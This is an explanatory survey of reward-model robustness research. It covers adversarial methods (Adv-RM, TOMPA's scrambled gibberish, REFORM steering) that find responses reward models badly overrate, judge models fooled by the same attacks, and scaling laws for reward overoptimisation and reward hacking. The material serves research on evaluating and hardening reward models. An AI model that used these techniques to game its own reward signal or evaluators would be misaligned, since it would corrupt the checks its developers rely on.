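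Both the high weight and the threshold are essential. At λ = 1, a response with scores of 5 and 2 gets the same reward as one with scores of 1.5 and −1.5, although both reward models rate the first response as good and differ only on how good it is. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the attack success rate fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. Without the threshold, a response with scores of −3 and −4 would get a reward of 37, more than the 31.5 above, even though the target model also gives it a low score. Removing the threshold reduced the success rate to zero.

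Because of the high weight, lowering the second reward model's score by a point adds 10 to the attack reward, while raising the target's score by a point adds only 1. Once a response has cleared the threshold, the attack model gains little reward from raising the target's score further, whereas an ordinary policy is trained to get the highest score possible. Adv-RM is therefore good at finding bad responses that the target rates above average, but these aren't necessarily the responses that the target overrates most.

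### Disagreement as a sign of low quality

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons should mostly agree on responses like those in the training data, but their scores can diverge on very different responses. Bukharin and colleagues argue that these responses are probably bad, because they differ greatly from the expert responses that developers collect.

They tested this in a synthetic setting, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They relabelled a dataset of preference pairs with it, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels. The two models differed only in the order in which they saw the data. On ordinary responses, disagreement between them was almost unrelated to quality (its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05). On the attack model's responses, where disagreement was higher, the correlation was −0.70.

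So large disagreements are a useful warning, but small ones are mostly noise. This is why Bukharin and colleagues doubt that developers should subtract disagreement from the reward during ordinary training, as some earlier methods do.

A filter then keeps only the attack responses that score above T(x) with the target and whose disagreement, r₁ − λr₂, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Without this filter, the success rate was 73.3% instead of 92.9%.

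### Two success criteria

The filter doesn't use the gold reward, so the evaluator still has to check whether the surviving responses are bad. Bukharin and colleagues use the same two criteria as for TextFooler. Under the standard criterion, the target must score the attack response above its partner, and the gold reward must score it below. The strict criterion instead uses the attack response's z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations it is from the average score of the starting model's ordinary responses. The target z-score must be above 0 and the gold z-score below −1.96.

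Suppose an attack response has a target z of 1.5. If its gold z is −3, it passes the strict test. If its gold z is −0.4, it fails the strict test, and the standard test depends on the partner:

| Partner's target z | Partner's gold z | Standard criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Success |
| 0.2 | −0.9 | Failure: the attack response really is better |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | Failure: the target ranks the pair correctly |

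If scores follow a normal distribution, this slightly weak answer would pass the standard test when paired with 59% to 66% of ordinary answers. The test therefore counts ordinary ranking errors as attacks. Even without an attacker, a reward model that misorders a quarter of ordinary pairs would overrate a randomly chosen member of a pair about 12.5% of the time.

A response is much less likely to meet the strict criterion by chance. The paper describes this criterion as the bottom 5% of ordinary responses, but a z below −1.96 is the bottom 2.5% of a normal distribution. (The 5% figure covers both tails, and the cutoff for the bottom 5% would be about −1.64.) If the target's scores track quality at all, fewer than half of those responses should also score above average with the target, so chance would produce a strict success less than about 1.25% of the time.

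The strict test doesn't require a high score from the target. A response with a target z of 0.1 and a gold z of −3 counts as a success, yet the target would rank it below about 46% of ordinary responses. The target overrates this response, but best-of-n selection would rarely return it.

### Results against five kinds of attack

In the synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with TextFooler and three other sources of attack responses. The first was a language model that rewrote responses in five styles, including Shakespearean English and satire. The second used responses to other prompts. The third was an ordinary policy that they trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

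| Attack | Standard, training prompts | Strict, training prompts | Standard, held-out prompts | Strict, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |
| TextFooler | 9.6% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Style transfer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Responses to other prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Over-optimised policy | 8.3% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 1.3% |

The choice of criterion hardly matters for Adv-RM because the gap is so large. Under the strict criterion, the over-optimised policy's 1.3% is about what chance could produce. Bukharin and colleagues examined that policy's responses and found that many were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

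This last row is a reason to be cautious about reading the first as a forecast. A policy trained well past its best point wrote almost no responses of the kind that Adv-RM found for every held-out prompt. Adv-RM shows that a language model can find serious errors in a reward model when it is trained to look for them. An ordinary policy gets no reward for lowering the second reward model's score, so it may take far longer to reach the same errors, or may reach different ones.

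The comparison is also uneven in effort, because Adv-RM trained an attack model with reinforcement learning and then picked the best of four responses per prompt, while TextFooler involved no training.

### What happens when people judge

For real reward models there is no gold reward to compute, so Bukharin and colleagues used human annotators and two judge models, with the standard criterion only. They attacked three models from the top of the RewardBench ranking:

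| Target | Attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | Over-optimised policy | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| | Over-optimised policy | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| | Over-optimised policy | 18% | 23% | 19% |

These are bad results for leading reward models. The human figures come from about 50 samples each, too few for the difference between 83% and 79% to be meaningful, and a perfect score on 50 samples is compatible with a true rate as low as about 94%. Each model had its own weakness: repeated prompts for the Skywork model, gibberish inside long texts for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, and missing punctuation for the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron.

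Human annotators and DeepSeek-R1 both judged most attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron successful, but Llama 405B puts the success rate at 24%, about 59 points below the human figure. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. Llama 405B's verdicts on the other two targets are close to the human ones, so it doesn't generally undercount Adv-RM's successful attacks.

The most likely explanation, which Bukharin and colleagues suggest, is that an attack can also fool the judge. If a judge model gives little weight to nonsense buried in a long answer, it makes the same mistake as the target, and the evaluator records a failed attack. Both models also come from the Llama family, so they may share some weaknesses. The voting rule could add to the effect. Each judge model compared every pair in both orders, and its preference counted only if it was the same both times, so an inconsistent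 preference would also produce a failed attack.

An evaluator who relied on Llama 405B would conclude that the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron is by far the most robust of the three, but the human annotators found it about as vulnerable as the larger Nemotron. The judge model's error grows as attacks improve, because responses that look good on the surface are the most likely to fool it.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested each set of attacks on the other reward models. The attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and those on the two Nemotron models didn't transfer to each other. These results don't establish that each reward model has different errors, because the method made weak transfer likely for some pairs. When the target was the Skywork model or the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, the second reward model was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron. The attack model was therefore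 trained to write responses that the 70-billion-parameter model scores low, so those attacks were unlikely to transfer to it.

### Retraining on the attacks

Once an attack model has found bad responses with high scores, a developer can use them as training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt, labelled the ordinary response as better without having a person check, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data. They chose ordinary responses that the target reward model scored above average, to avoid teaching the new reward model to prefer a bad answer.

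They then trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, added the new failures and trained again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attack responses resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

In the synthetic setting, training against the new reward models only slightly raised the best gold reward that a policy reached. The main benefit came later in training, when reward hacking was minimal and responses grew little in length. With real preference data, policies trained against the new models kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as in conventional training. Averaging several reward models, or subtracting their disagreement from the average, did not make training as stable. The strongest alternative was RRM, which adds responses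 to other prompts as extra training examples and could be combined with Adv-RM.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. It rose about 3 points on the hard chat pairs and fell about 1 point on the easy ones. As with the adversarial training by Tamber and colleagues, a change that matters a lot in training barely affects preference accuracy.

Two rounds of Adv-RM triple the compute of a conventional training run, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. In a conventional run, training an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 32 GPU-hours and training a policy takes 192. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 GPU-hours for an attack model and 32 for another reward model. An evaluator who only wants to measure a reward model needs about 192 GPU-hours for one attack run at this scale.

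The new reward models resist the same kind of attack that supplied their training data. As Tamber and colleagues point out, Bukharin and colleagues did not test them on standard attacks such as token swaps, and a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness anyway. Policy training with the new reward models also stayed stable for longer, which is better evidence because those policies were not Adv-RM attackers. But this result comes from 8-billion-parameter reward models, and the three leading models were not retrained this way.

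### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Establishing that Adv-RM's responses are bad takes a lot of work. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by attacking with text so broken that nobody would need to check it. Its method, TOMPA, needs no second reward model and no access to the target's weights.

An attack model would rarely produce gibberish by itself, because it has learned to write fluent text, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model sometimes writes. Zhang and colleagues get around this with a fixed table that replaces every token with another, so that training searches among meaningless strings. The attack model writes an ordinary sentence, the table turns it into unrelated fragments, and the reward model scores the fragments. Training then makes the original tokens more likely if their scrambled version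 scored well.

Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of table. One shuffles the vocabulary at random, and the other replaces each token in the attack model's vocabulary with the token that has the same number in the reward model's vocabulary. The main target was an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. For each of 100 prompts, they scored eight attack responses and one answer by GPT-5. An attack succeeded if it outscored the GPT-5 answer.

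| Response | Llama-based Skywork: mean score | Llama-based Skywork: success | Qwen-based Skywork: mean score | Qwen-based Skywork: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Scores from different reward models have no common unit, so the Qwen-based model's lower scores don't mean it is safer. Within one model, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into predicted odds that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring response. The gap between +43.78 and +17.48 is 26.3 points, or odds of about 260 billion to 1 in favor of the gibberish.

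The random-token results are the most informative in the table. The Llama-based model would have scored perfectly on a fixed test of whether it prefers nonsense to good answers. It generally gives nonsense low scores, and the scrambled text scored even lower before training, with a mean of −18.15 and a success rate of 1.1%. Optimisation found the model's errors even though they are rare among all possible strings.

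They can also be fragile. Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the mismatched-vocabulary attack to various lengths and scored them. Up to 1,792 tokens, the mean score stayed below that of the GPT-5 answers, so a developer who scored only the first half of each response would have missed the problem. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the mean jumped from about +7 to over +30, so the score doesn't simply rise a little with each fragment.

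TOMPA's responses are easy to judge as bad, but their relevance to ordinary training is harder to establish. A policy in ordinary training has no table that scrambles its output, so it would practically never write such strings or GCG's suffixes. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the KL penalty. The result is therefore strong evidence that a leading reward model can be wrong by an enormous margin, but it only weakly suggests that a policy will learn to write such responses. Someone who can submit any text to a system that ranks by reward isn't limited to what a policy would write.

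Zhang and colleagues contrast their work with Adv-RM, whose responses they describe as readable, although Adv-RM's attacks on one of the Nemotron models also contained gibberish.

### Steering with the reward model itself

Both methods look for bad responses with high scores. A reward model can also fail by giving a good response a low score, which teaches a policy to avoid good answers. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses a method called REFORM to search for both kinds of error. REFORM steers the attack model one token at a time instead of training it against the reward model's scores.

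To find a bad response with a high score, they start with a policy that has learned from preference pairs with the labels swapped, so it tends to write what annotators reject. At each position, this policy proposes its five most likely next tokens. REFORM picks the token t that maximises

r(x, y + t) + α · log π⁻(t | x, y)

where y is the response so far, y + t is the response with the new token added, π⁻ is the swapped-label policy, and α sets how much fluency counts. To find good responses with low scores, Pathmanathan and Huang start from a policy trained on the correct labels and steer towards low scores instead.

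The search uses the reward model to score unfinished responses, although the model was trained on complete ones. Computing the expected score across all possible continuations instead would be impractical. Earlier work on steering found that scoring unfinished text works well enough in practice, though the theory doesn't justify it.

REFORM counts a response as good if it comes from the policy trained on the correct labels, and as bad if it comes from the one trained on swapped labels. The search has found a reward model failure if a good response scores below the original rejected response, or a bad one scores above the original chosen response. The paper then used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the new responses were about as harmful or harmless as the originals.

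On two datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness, REFORM was better at finding good responses with low scores than random edits or prompting a language model. The simpler methods were about as good as REFORM at finding bad responses with high scores. REFORM found more of these bad responses when the policy could propose ten or more tokens at each step instead of five, but the text became harder to read.

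The examples show that labeling responses by their origin can be unreliable. One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The chosen answer suggests glitter or confetti, and the rejected one suggests cat litter and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. REFORM's "good" response is a rambling refusal full of misspellings, which the reward model scored at −3.56, below the rejected answer's 0.73. Pathmanathan and Huang count this as a failure of the reward model. The refusal is harmless, but it is barely literate and declines a fairly innocent request, and I doubt that every annotator would prefer it. In another example, the chosen response answers a request for help stealing personal data, so a bad response that outscores it shows only that the reward model ranks one harmful answer over another.

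Pathmanathan and Huang then added the failures found for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently to the training data, and trained the model again from scratch. To test it, they padded, capitalised, repeated or misspelled parts of the responses and measured how much preference accuracy fell. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they put the average improvement in robustness at 35% to 45%. If this means a proportionally smaller fall, a 20% drop in accuracy would become a drop of 11% to 13%. Resistance to capitalised words did not improve. The test is also fairly close to the training data, since the failures that REFORM found included odd capitals, padding and misspellings.

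Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs each, both changes could be chance. Training from scratch mattered, because when Pathmanathan and Huang only fine-tuned the existing reward model on the failures, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Policies trained with the new reward model were about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful, according to Gemini.

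### What the success rate depends on

The judge matters most when attacks are subtle, as the 83% and 24% for the same target show. One way to rely less on the judge is to choose tasks where it is clear in advance what a bad answer looks like. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) does this for rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model uses to score answers. Its main benchmark has 150 impossible tasks. An attack model reads the rubric and writes an answer to get the highest score, and a judge model scores the answer strictly by the rubric. A separate verifier then checks the answer against a certificate fixed for that task, which is a much narrower job than deciding which of two responses is better. However, the verifier is still a language model, and it and the attack model are both versions of Claude Opus, so they could share blind spots.

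The reference response determines how high the target model must score an attack. TOMPA's attacks had to outscore GPT-5, while Adv-RM's training pairs used responses from an 8-billion-parameter model, which are easier to outscore. The choice hardly matters for TOMPA's strongest attack, because even the lowest of the eight scores per prompt averaged +42.78. On the Qwen-based model, the attacks led by only 7 to 9 points on average, so different references could change the success rate. When a judge decides whether the attack response is worse than the reference, a better reference helps the attack by making its response look worse, but is also harder to outscore.

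The attacker's budget includes both the attack model's training and the number of responses it may write. The success rate of TOMPA's shuffled-vocabulary attack rose from 1.1% to 100% through training alone, against the same reward model and with the same table. An evaluator who stopped early could have reported any figure in between. More attempts also raise the success rate. If each response independently had a 44% chance of success, an attacker who wrote four and could tell which one worked would succeed on about 90% of prompts.

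Using a second reward model limits which errors the attack can find. Suppose both reward models learned from data in which longer answers usually won, and both give a poor, padded answer a score of 3. With λ = 10, the padded answer's attack reward is 3 − 30 = −27. A response that scores 0.5 with the target and −1 with the second reward model gets 10.5, so the attack model learns to avoid padding. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss responses that every reward model overrates. This omission is serious because errors from the training data are likely to affect many reward models, and a policy can exploit them as well as any others. The two reward models in the synthetic setting probably shared many errors, since they differed only in the order of their data.

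The second reward model also sometimes makes the opposite mistake and underrates a good response, and the attack model is then rewarded for finding it. This may explain some of the attacks on the two Nemotron models that human annotators did not confirm.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) replaces the second reward model with an auditor, a model that estimates the probability A that a response is genuine and not an exploit. The attack model maximises

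r(x, y) + λ · log A − β · KL

where the KL term keeps its writing close to ordinary language. With λ = 1, an auditor that puts the probability at 1% costs the attacker 4.6 points, so an exploit worth 3 extra points doesn't pay. If the auditor puts the probability at 20%, the cost is only 1.6 points and the exploit does pay.

This attack model learns to write responses that the target overrates and the auditor fails to flag. The penalty also makes these responses more like what a policy might write than TOMPA's gibberish is. But because the attack model has trained to get past the auditor, only a judge outside the training loop can confirm that the responses are bad. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains a checker against an opponent in a similar way for step-by-step reasoning, where the judge can look for a definite error, such as a wrong step in a mathematical solution.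 For open-ended answers, the evaluator has to ask people or use a judge model that might also overrate the same response.

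## How far a policy can be optimised before quality falls

The Adv-RM and TOMPA attacks don't show when an ordinary policy would start to exploit a reward model's errors. An evaluator can test this directly by training a policy against the reward model and recording when true quality starts to fall. In 2025, Bukharin and colleagues called this the only known reliable measure of robustness.

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires checking it many times during optimisation, because comparing only the first and last policies doesn't show whether quality is still improving or peaked long ago. Using human judges for so many checks is expensive, so most of what researchers know about this point comes from experiments that use a model as the judge instead.

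### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the set-up that Bukharin and colleagues later used for their synthetic tests:

1. A policy writes pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters scores both, and the response with the higher score becomes the chosen one.
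3. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learn from 90,000 of these pairs. They have between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning optimises against a proxy, while the gold model scores the results. These gold scores play no part in the optimisation.

The gold model takes the place of the annotators, and the proxy takes the place of a real reward model. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

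One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 responses, the proxy scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. The gold score fluctuates like this on a single prompt as the number of responses grows, but its average over many prompts rises smoothly and then falls.

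### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. They then fitted the gold reward R with one curve for each method:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

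The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, not by deriving them, but the best-of-n formula, chosen using data only up to n = 1,000, successfully predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

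A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). (One figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b) as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its height is b·exp(a/b − 1).

For best-of-n with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 1.5, which is a KL of 2.25, or about n = 25.

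| n | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.28 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

Selecting from four samples gives more than three quarters of the largest possible gain in quality. Going from 25 samples to 100 quadruples the compute used for sampling and makes the selected responses slightly worse, although the proxy's score keeps rising. At about 22,000 samples, the selected responses are no better than a single random one.

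The reinforcement learning peak is much harder to predict from a short run than the best-of-n peak, because it depends exponentially on a/b. If a/b is 3, the peak is at d = 7.4, which is a KL of 55. If b is really 10% lower, the peak moves to a KL of 106. The same error in b moves the best-of-n peak only from a KL of 2.25 to 2.78.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting for a higher proxy score then always raises the expected gold score, by the share

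Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

of the increase. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The developer gets less than the proxy promised, but never a loss.

For quality to fall, bad responses have to be concentrated among the very highest scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this precise for best-of-n. If q(u) is the average true quality of responses at percentile u of the proxy score (with u running from 0 to 1), the expected quality of the selected response is

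∫ q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

and the paper calls the n at which this stops rising the hacking threshold.

Even with an almost perfect proxy, quality can start to fall after little optimisation. Suppose a proxy ranks 999 of every 1,000 responses correctly, with quality rising evenly from 0 to 1, but puts one worthless response in every 1,000 above all the others. If the optimiser picks the highest-scoring of n responses, the expected quality is about n/(n + 1) × 0.999ⁿ⁺¹. This is 0.50 at n = 1, peaks at 0.94 at n = 31 and falls to 0.37 at n = 1,000. The one misranked response in a thousand would barely affect the result of an ordinary accuracy test. As Liu and colleagues put it in statistical terms, the relevant measure is the loss in quality at the response the optimiser picks, not the reward model's average error.

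Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to errors of this second kind, which appear when optimisation pushes responses away from the proxy's training data. They therefore interpret a lower b as better robustness. In this set-up, b is probably the closest number to a robustness coefficient, though only for one optimisation method at a time.

### Larger reward models and more data

In the 2022 experiments, larger proxy reward models did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy size, while *b* fell as the proxy grew. When *a* is constant, a lower *b* means the policy can be optimised further before quality peaks.

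More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but less regularly, and Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

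These were GPT-3 models, and later work has changed the picture in places. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the data question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They proved that in a simplified model

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The K part holds even for a policy that knows the gold reward exactly, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can improve only so much. The M part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others.

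The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ignoring p, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, which supports twice the KL and about 1.4 times the gain.

The simplified model treats each response's quality as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about similar ones, whereas real reward models do generalise. The law still fitted the experiments closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%, but Aouad and colleagues tested it with best-of-n and by reweighting responses, not by training a policy. The bound also levels off where a real gold score may fall, because it limits the best possible result and doesn't describe what happens when a flawed proxy is optimised further.

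Larger reward models also helped in a quite different setting, where policies were trained to write stories. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested generative reward models, which are language models that read two responses and write a verdict instead of returning a score. These reward models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, reward models larger than the policy still brought gains, although the trend was less regular for those that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict.

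The rise and fall also appears with other kinds of gold reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it with GPT-4's verdicts on summaries. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policies with the loosest KL limits peaked after only a quarter of the data. The exact formula is less certain, because the best-of-n formula fitted these results about as well as the one for reinforcement learning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The gold reward there is whether the answer is correct, so the decline doesn't occur only when one model judges another.

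The effect of policy size is unsettled. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but quality peaked at almost the same KL for both. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models overoptimised more, but in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so that result may reflect the size of the reward model instead.

Developers can also postpone the fall by retraining the reward model on fresh labels during the run. Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds would add b·d·log k to the gold reward if a and b stayed the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

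### Which number to report

An evaluator can report the number of training steps before the peak, the KL at the peak, the gold reward at the peak, or the loss after it. These can rank the same reward models differently. Here are two made-up ones under best-of-n:

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.4 |
| KL at the peak | 2.25 | 1.27 |
| Peak gold reward | 0.45 | 0.51 |
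| Gold reward at n = 8 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Gold reward at n = 1,000 | 0.28 | −0.18 |

Quality peaks later with A but reaches a higher peak with B. B is the better choice for a system that picks the best of 8 responses, but it is worse than no reward model for one that picks the best of 1,000. Which is more robust therefore depends on how much the developer plans to optimise. The position of the peak is particularly misleading by itself, because a reward model that gives every response the same score never causes a decline.

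Quality also falls in real training runs. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge's verdicts to give policies Elo ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that they had trained for the task, the policy reached 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With the untrained version of the same judge, the policy peaked lower but was rated higher at step 460, at 542. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the policy that peaked at 803 would, at that peak, win about 85% of comparisons with its own final version.

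Peak quality is the right measure for a developer who can stop at the peak, but stopping there requires a gold reward during training. Best-of-n has the same problem. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n achieves the best possible win rate if the developer tunes n well, but remains open to reward hacking. If the developer has no good estimate of where quality starts to fall, the loss after the peak matters more than peak quality.

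### Steps or KL

Training steps are easy to count, but the number a policy can take before quality falls depends on the learning rate, the batch size and much else. Bukharin and colleagues got their best conventional policy after 50 steps in the synthetic setting and after 80 with real preference data. These counts can't be used to compare the reward models' robustness, because the labels and the measure of quality also differed.

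The number of steps also understates differences in how far policies move. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Adv-RM's reward models allowed two to three times as many steps, which could therefore correspond to four to nine times the KL, or less if the penalty in those runs slowed the policy down.

KL avoids these problems within a single method, where it gave Gao and colleagues clean curves, but it is not a reliable way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to raise the gold reward and then to lower it, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. A policy's KL can grow without any change in quality, for example when it learns to write "large" wherever it used to write "big", while a small change in the right place can alter its behaviour a lot.

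Even with the same training method, the KL value at which quality falls may differ between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models of three sizes with a method that doesn't constrain the policy to stay near its starting point. At similar KL values, the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimised, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models had not collapsed.

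Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as a third unit, since best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against it. This helps when comparing methods under one reward model, but comparing two reward models this way requires some calibration because their scores have no common scale.

KL is better than the number of steps for comparing reward models, as long as everything else in the experiment stays the same. The gold reward at several fixed KL values is more useful than the position of the peak alone. Reporting the steps as well takes no extra work.

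### A result for the whole combination

The experiment has to hold many other things fixed, including the training algorithm. In the DPO experiments, a related method called IPO stayed closer to the starting policy than DPO did at the same penalty setting and was less prone to overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of almost all their runs. When they added one, the policy got a higher proxy score at each KL value but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, and for reasons they didn't know, that limit seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did.

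Which of two reward models performs better can depend on the other models used in training. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that answer directly with judges that reason first, and the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. A claim that a reward model "lasts 300 steps" therefore applies only to the particular policy, algorithm and penalty used.

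### The cost, and the quality of the gold reward

Bukharin and colleagues needed 192 GPU-hours for a policy run. At that rate, comparing ten reward models with three runs each would take 5,760 GPU-hours, excluding the time to check responses.

Best-of-n takes much less compute than reinforcement learning because it requires no training. The evaluator samples one large pool of responses per prompt, can estimate the results for every smaller n from that pool, and can score the same pool with the next reward model. But best-of-n can't reach KL divergences as high as reinforcement learning can, because a KL of 20 would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt.

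The need for human judgement is harder to avoid. Raychev and colleagues collected stories on 1,000 prompts every 10 steps, which made 47 sets in a typical run. Judging every story once would take 47,000 human judgements for a single curve. With only 50 comparisons per set, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a decline of 3 points would go unnoticed. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 2,500 comparisons per set.

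A gold model removes most of that noise, but it also makes errors. In the riddle experiment, the best of 30,000 responses was a definition of a pothole. The gold model gave it 0.55 and gave the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48, so the error appears on the curve as an improvement.

Treating the gold model's score as quality is legitimate in the synthetic set-up, because the gold model defines quality there and the experiment measures how well a proxy tracks the source of its labels. Applying the result to human preferences is a problem, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Their curves leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, including cases where an annotator picks a response that only looks right.

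Errors that the gold model and the proxy share are hard to see. Suppose that late in training a policy's answers improve in substance by 0.1, but the policy also starts to flatter the user. People would mark the flattery down by 0.3, but neither model penalises it. The gold reward then rises by 0.1 while true quality falls by 0.2. As a result, the measured peak in gold reward comes too late, and the reward model looks more robust than it is. Proxies are likely to share such errors when they learn from the gold model's labels.

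The gold judge for the stories was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of the votes on human-written stories it hadn't seen. Some of the disagreement must come from the votes, which are a noisy measure of quality. But nobody established how accurate the judge is on stories a policy writes after hundreds of optimisation steps, and the turning point depends on those stories. A limited check with a different judge model was inconclusive.

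## What a failed search for attacks can and cannot prove

After two rounds of retraining, Adv-RM could no longer find bad responses that the reward model overrated. Finding even one would have proved that the weakness was still there, but finding none doesn't prove that it is gone, because the search may have missed some.

A failed search can limit how common a reward model's errors are if its attempts are random samples from the policy being tested. If 300 independent samples contain no bad response with a high score, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of that policy's responses are of this kind. This doesn't limit how bad the worst error is, and best-of-n selection with a large n can still find rare errors. An attack model like Adv-RM's doesn't sample from the policy under test, so its failures don't limit how common the errors are.

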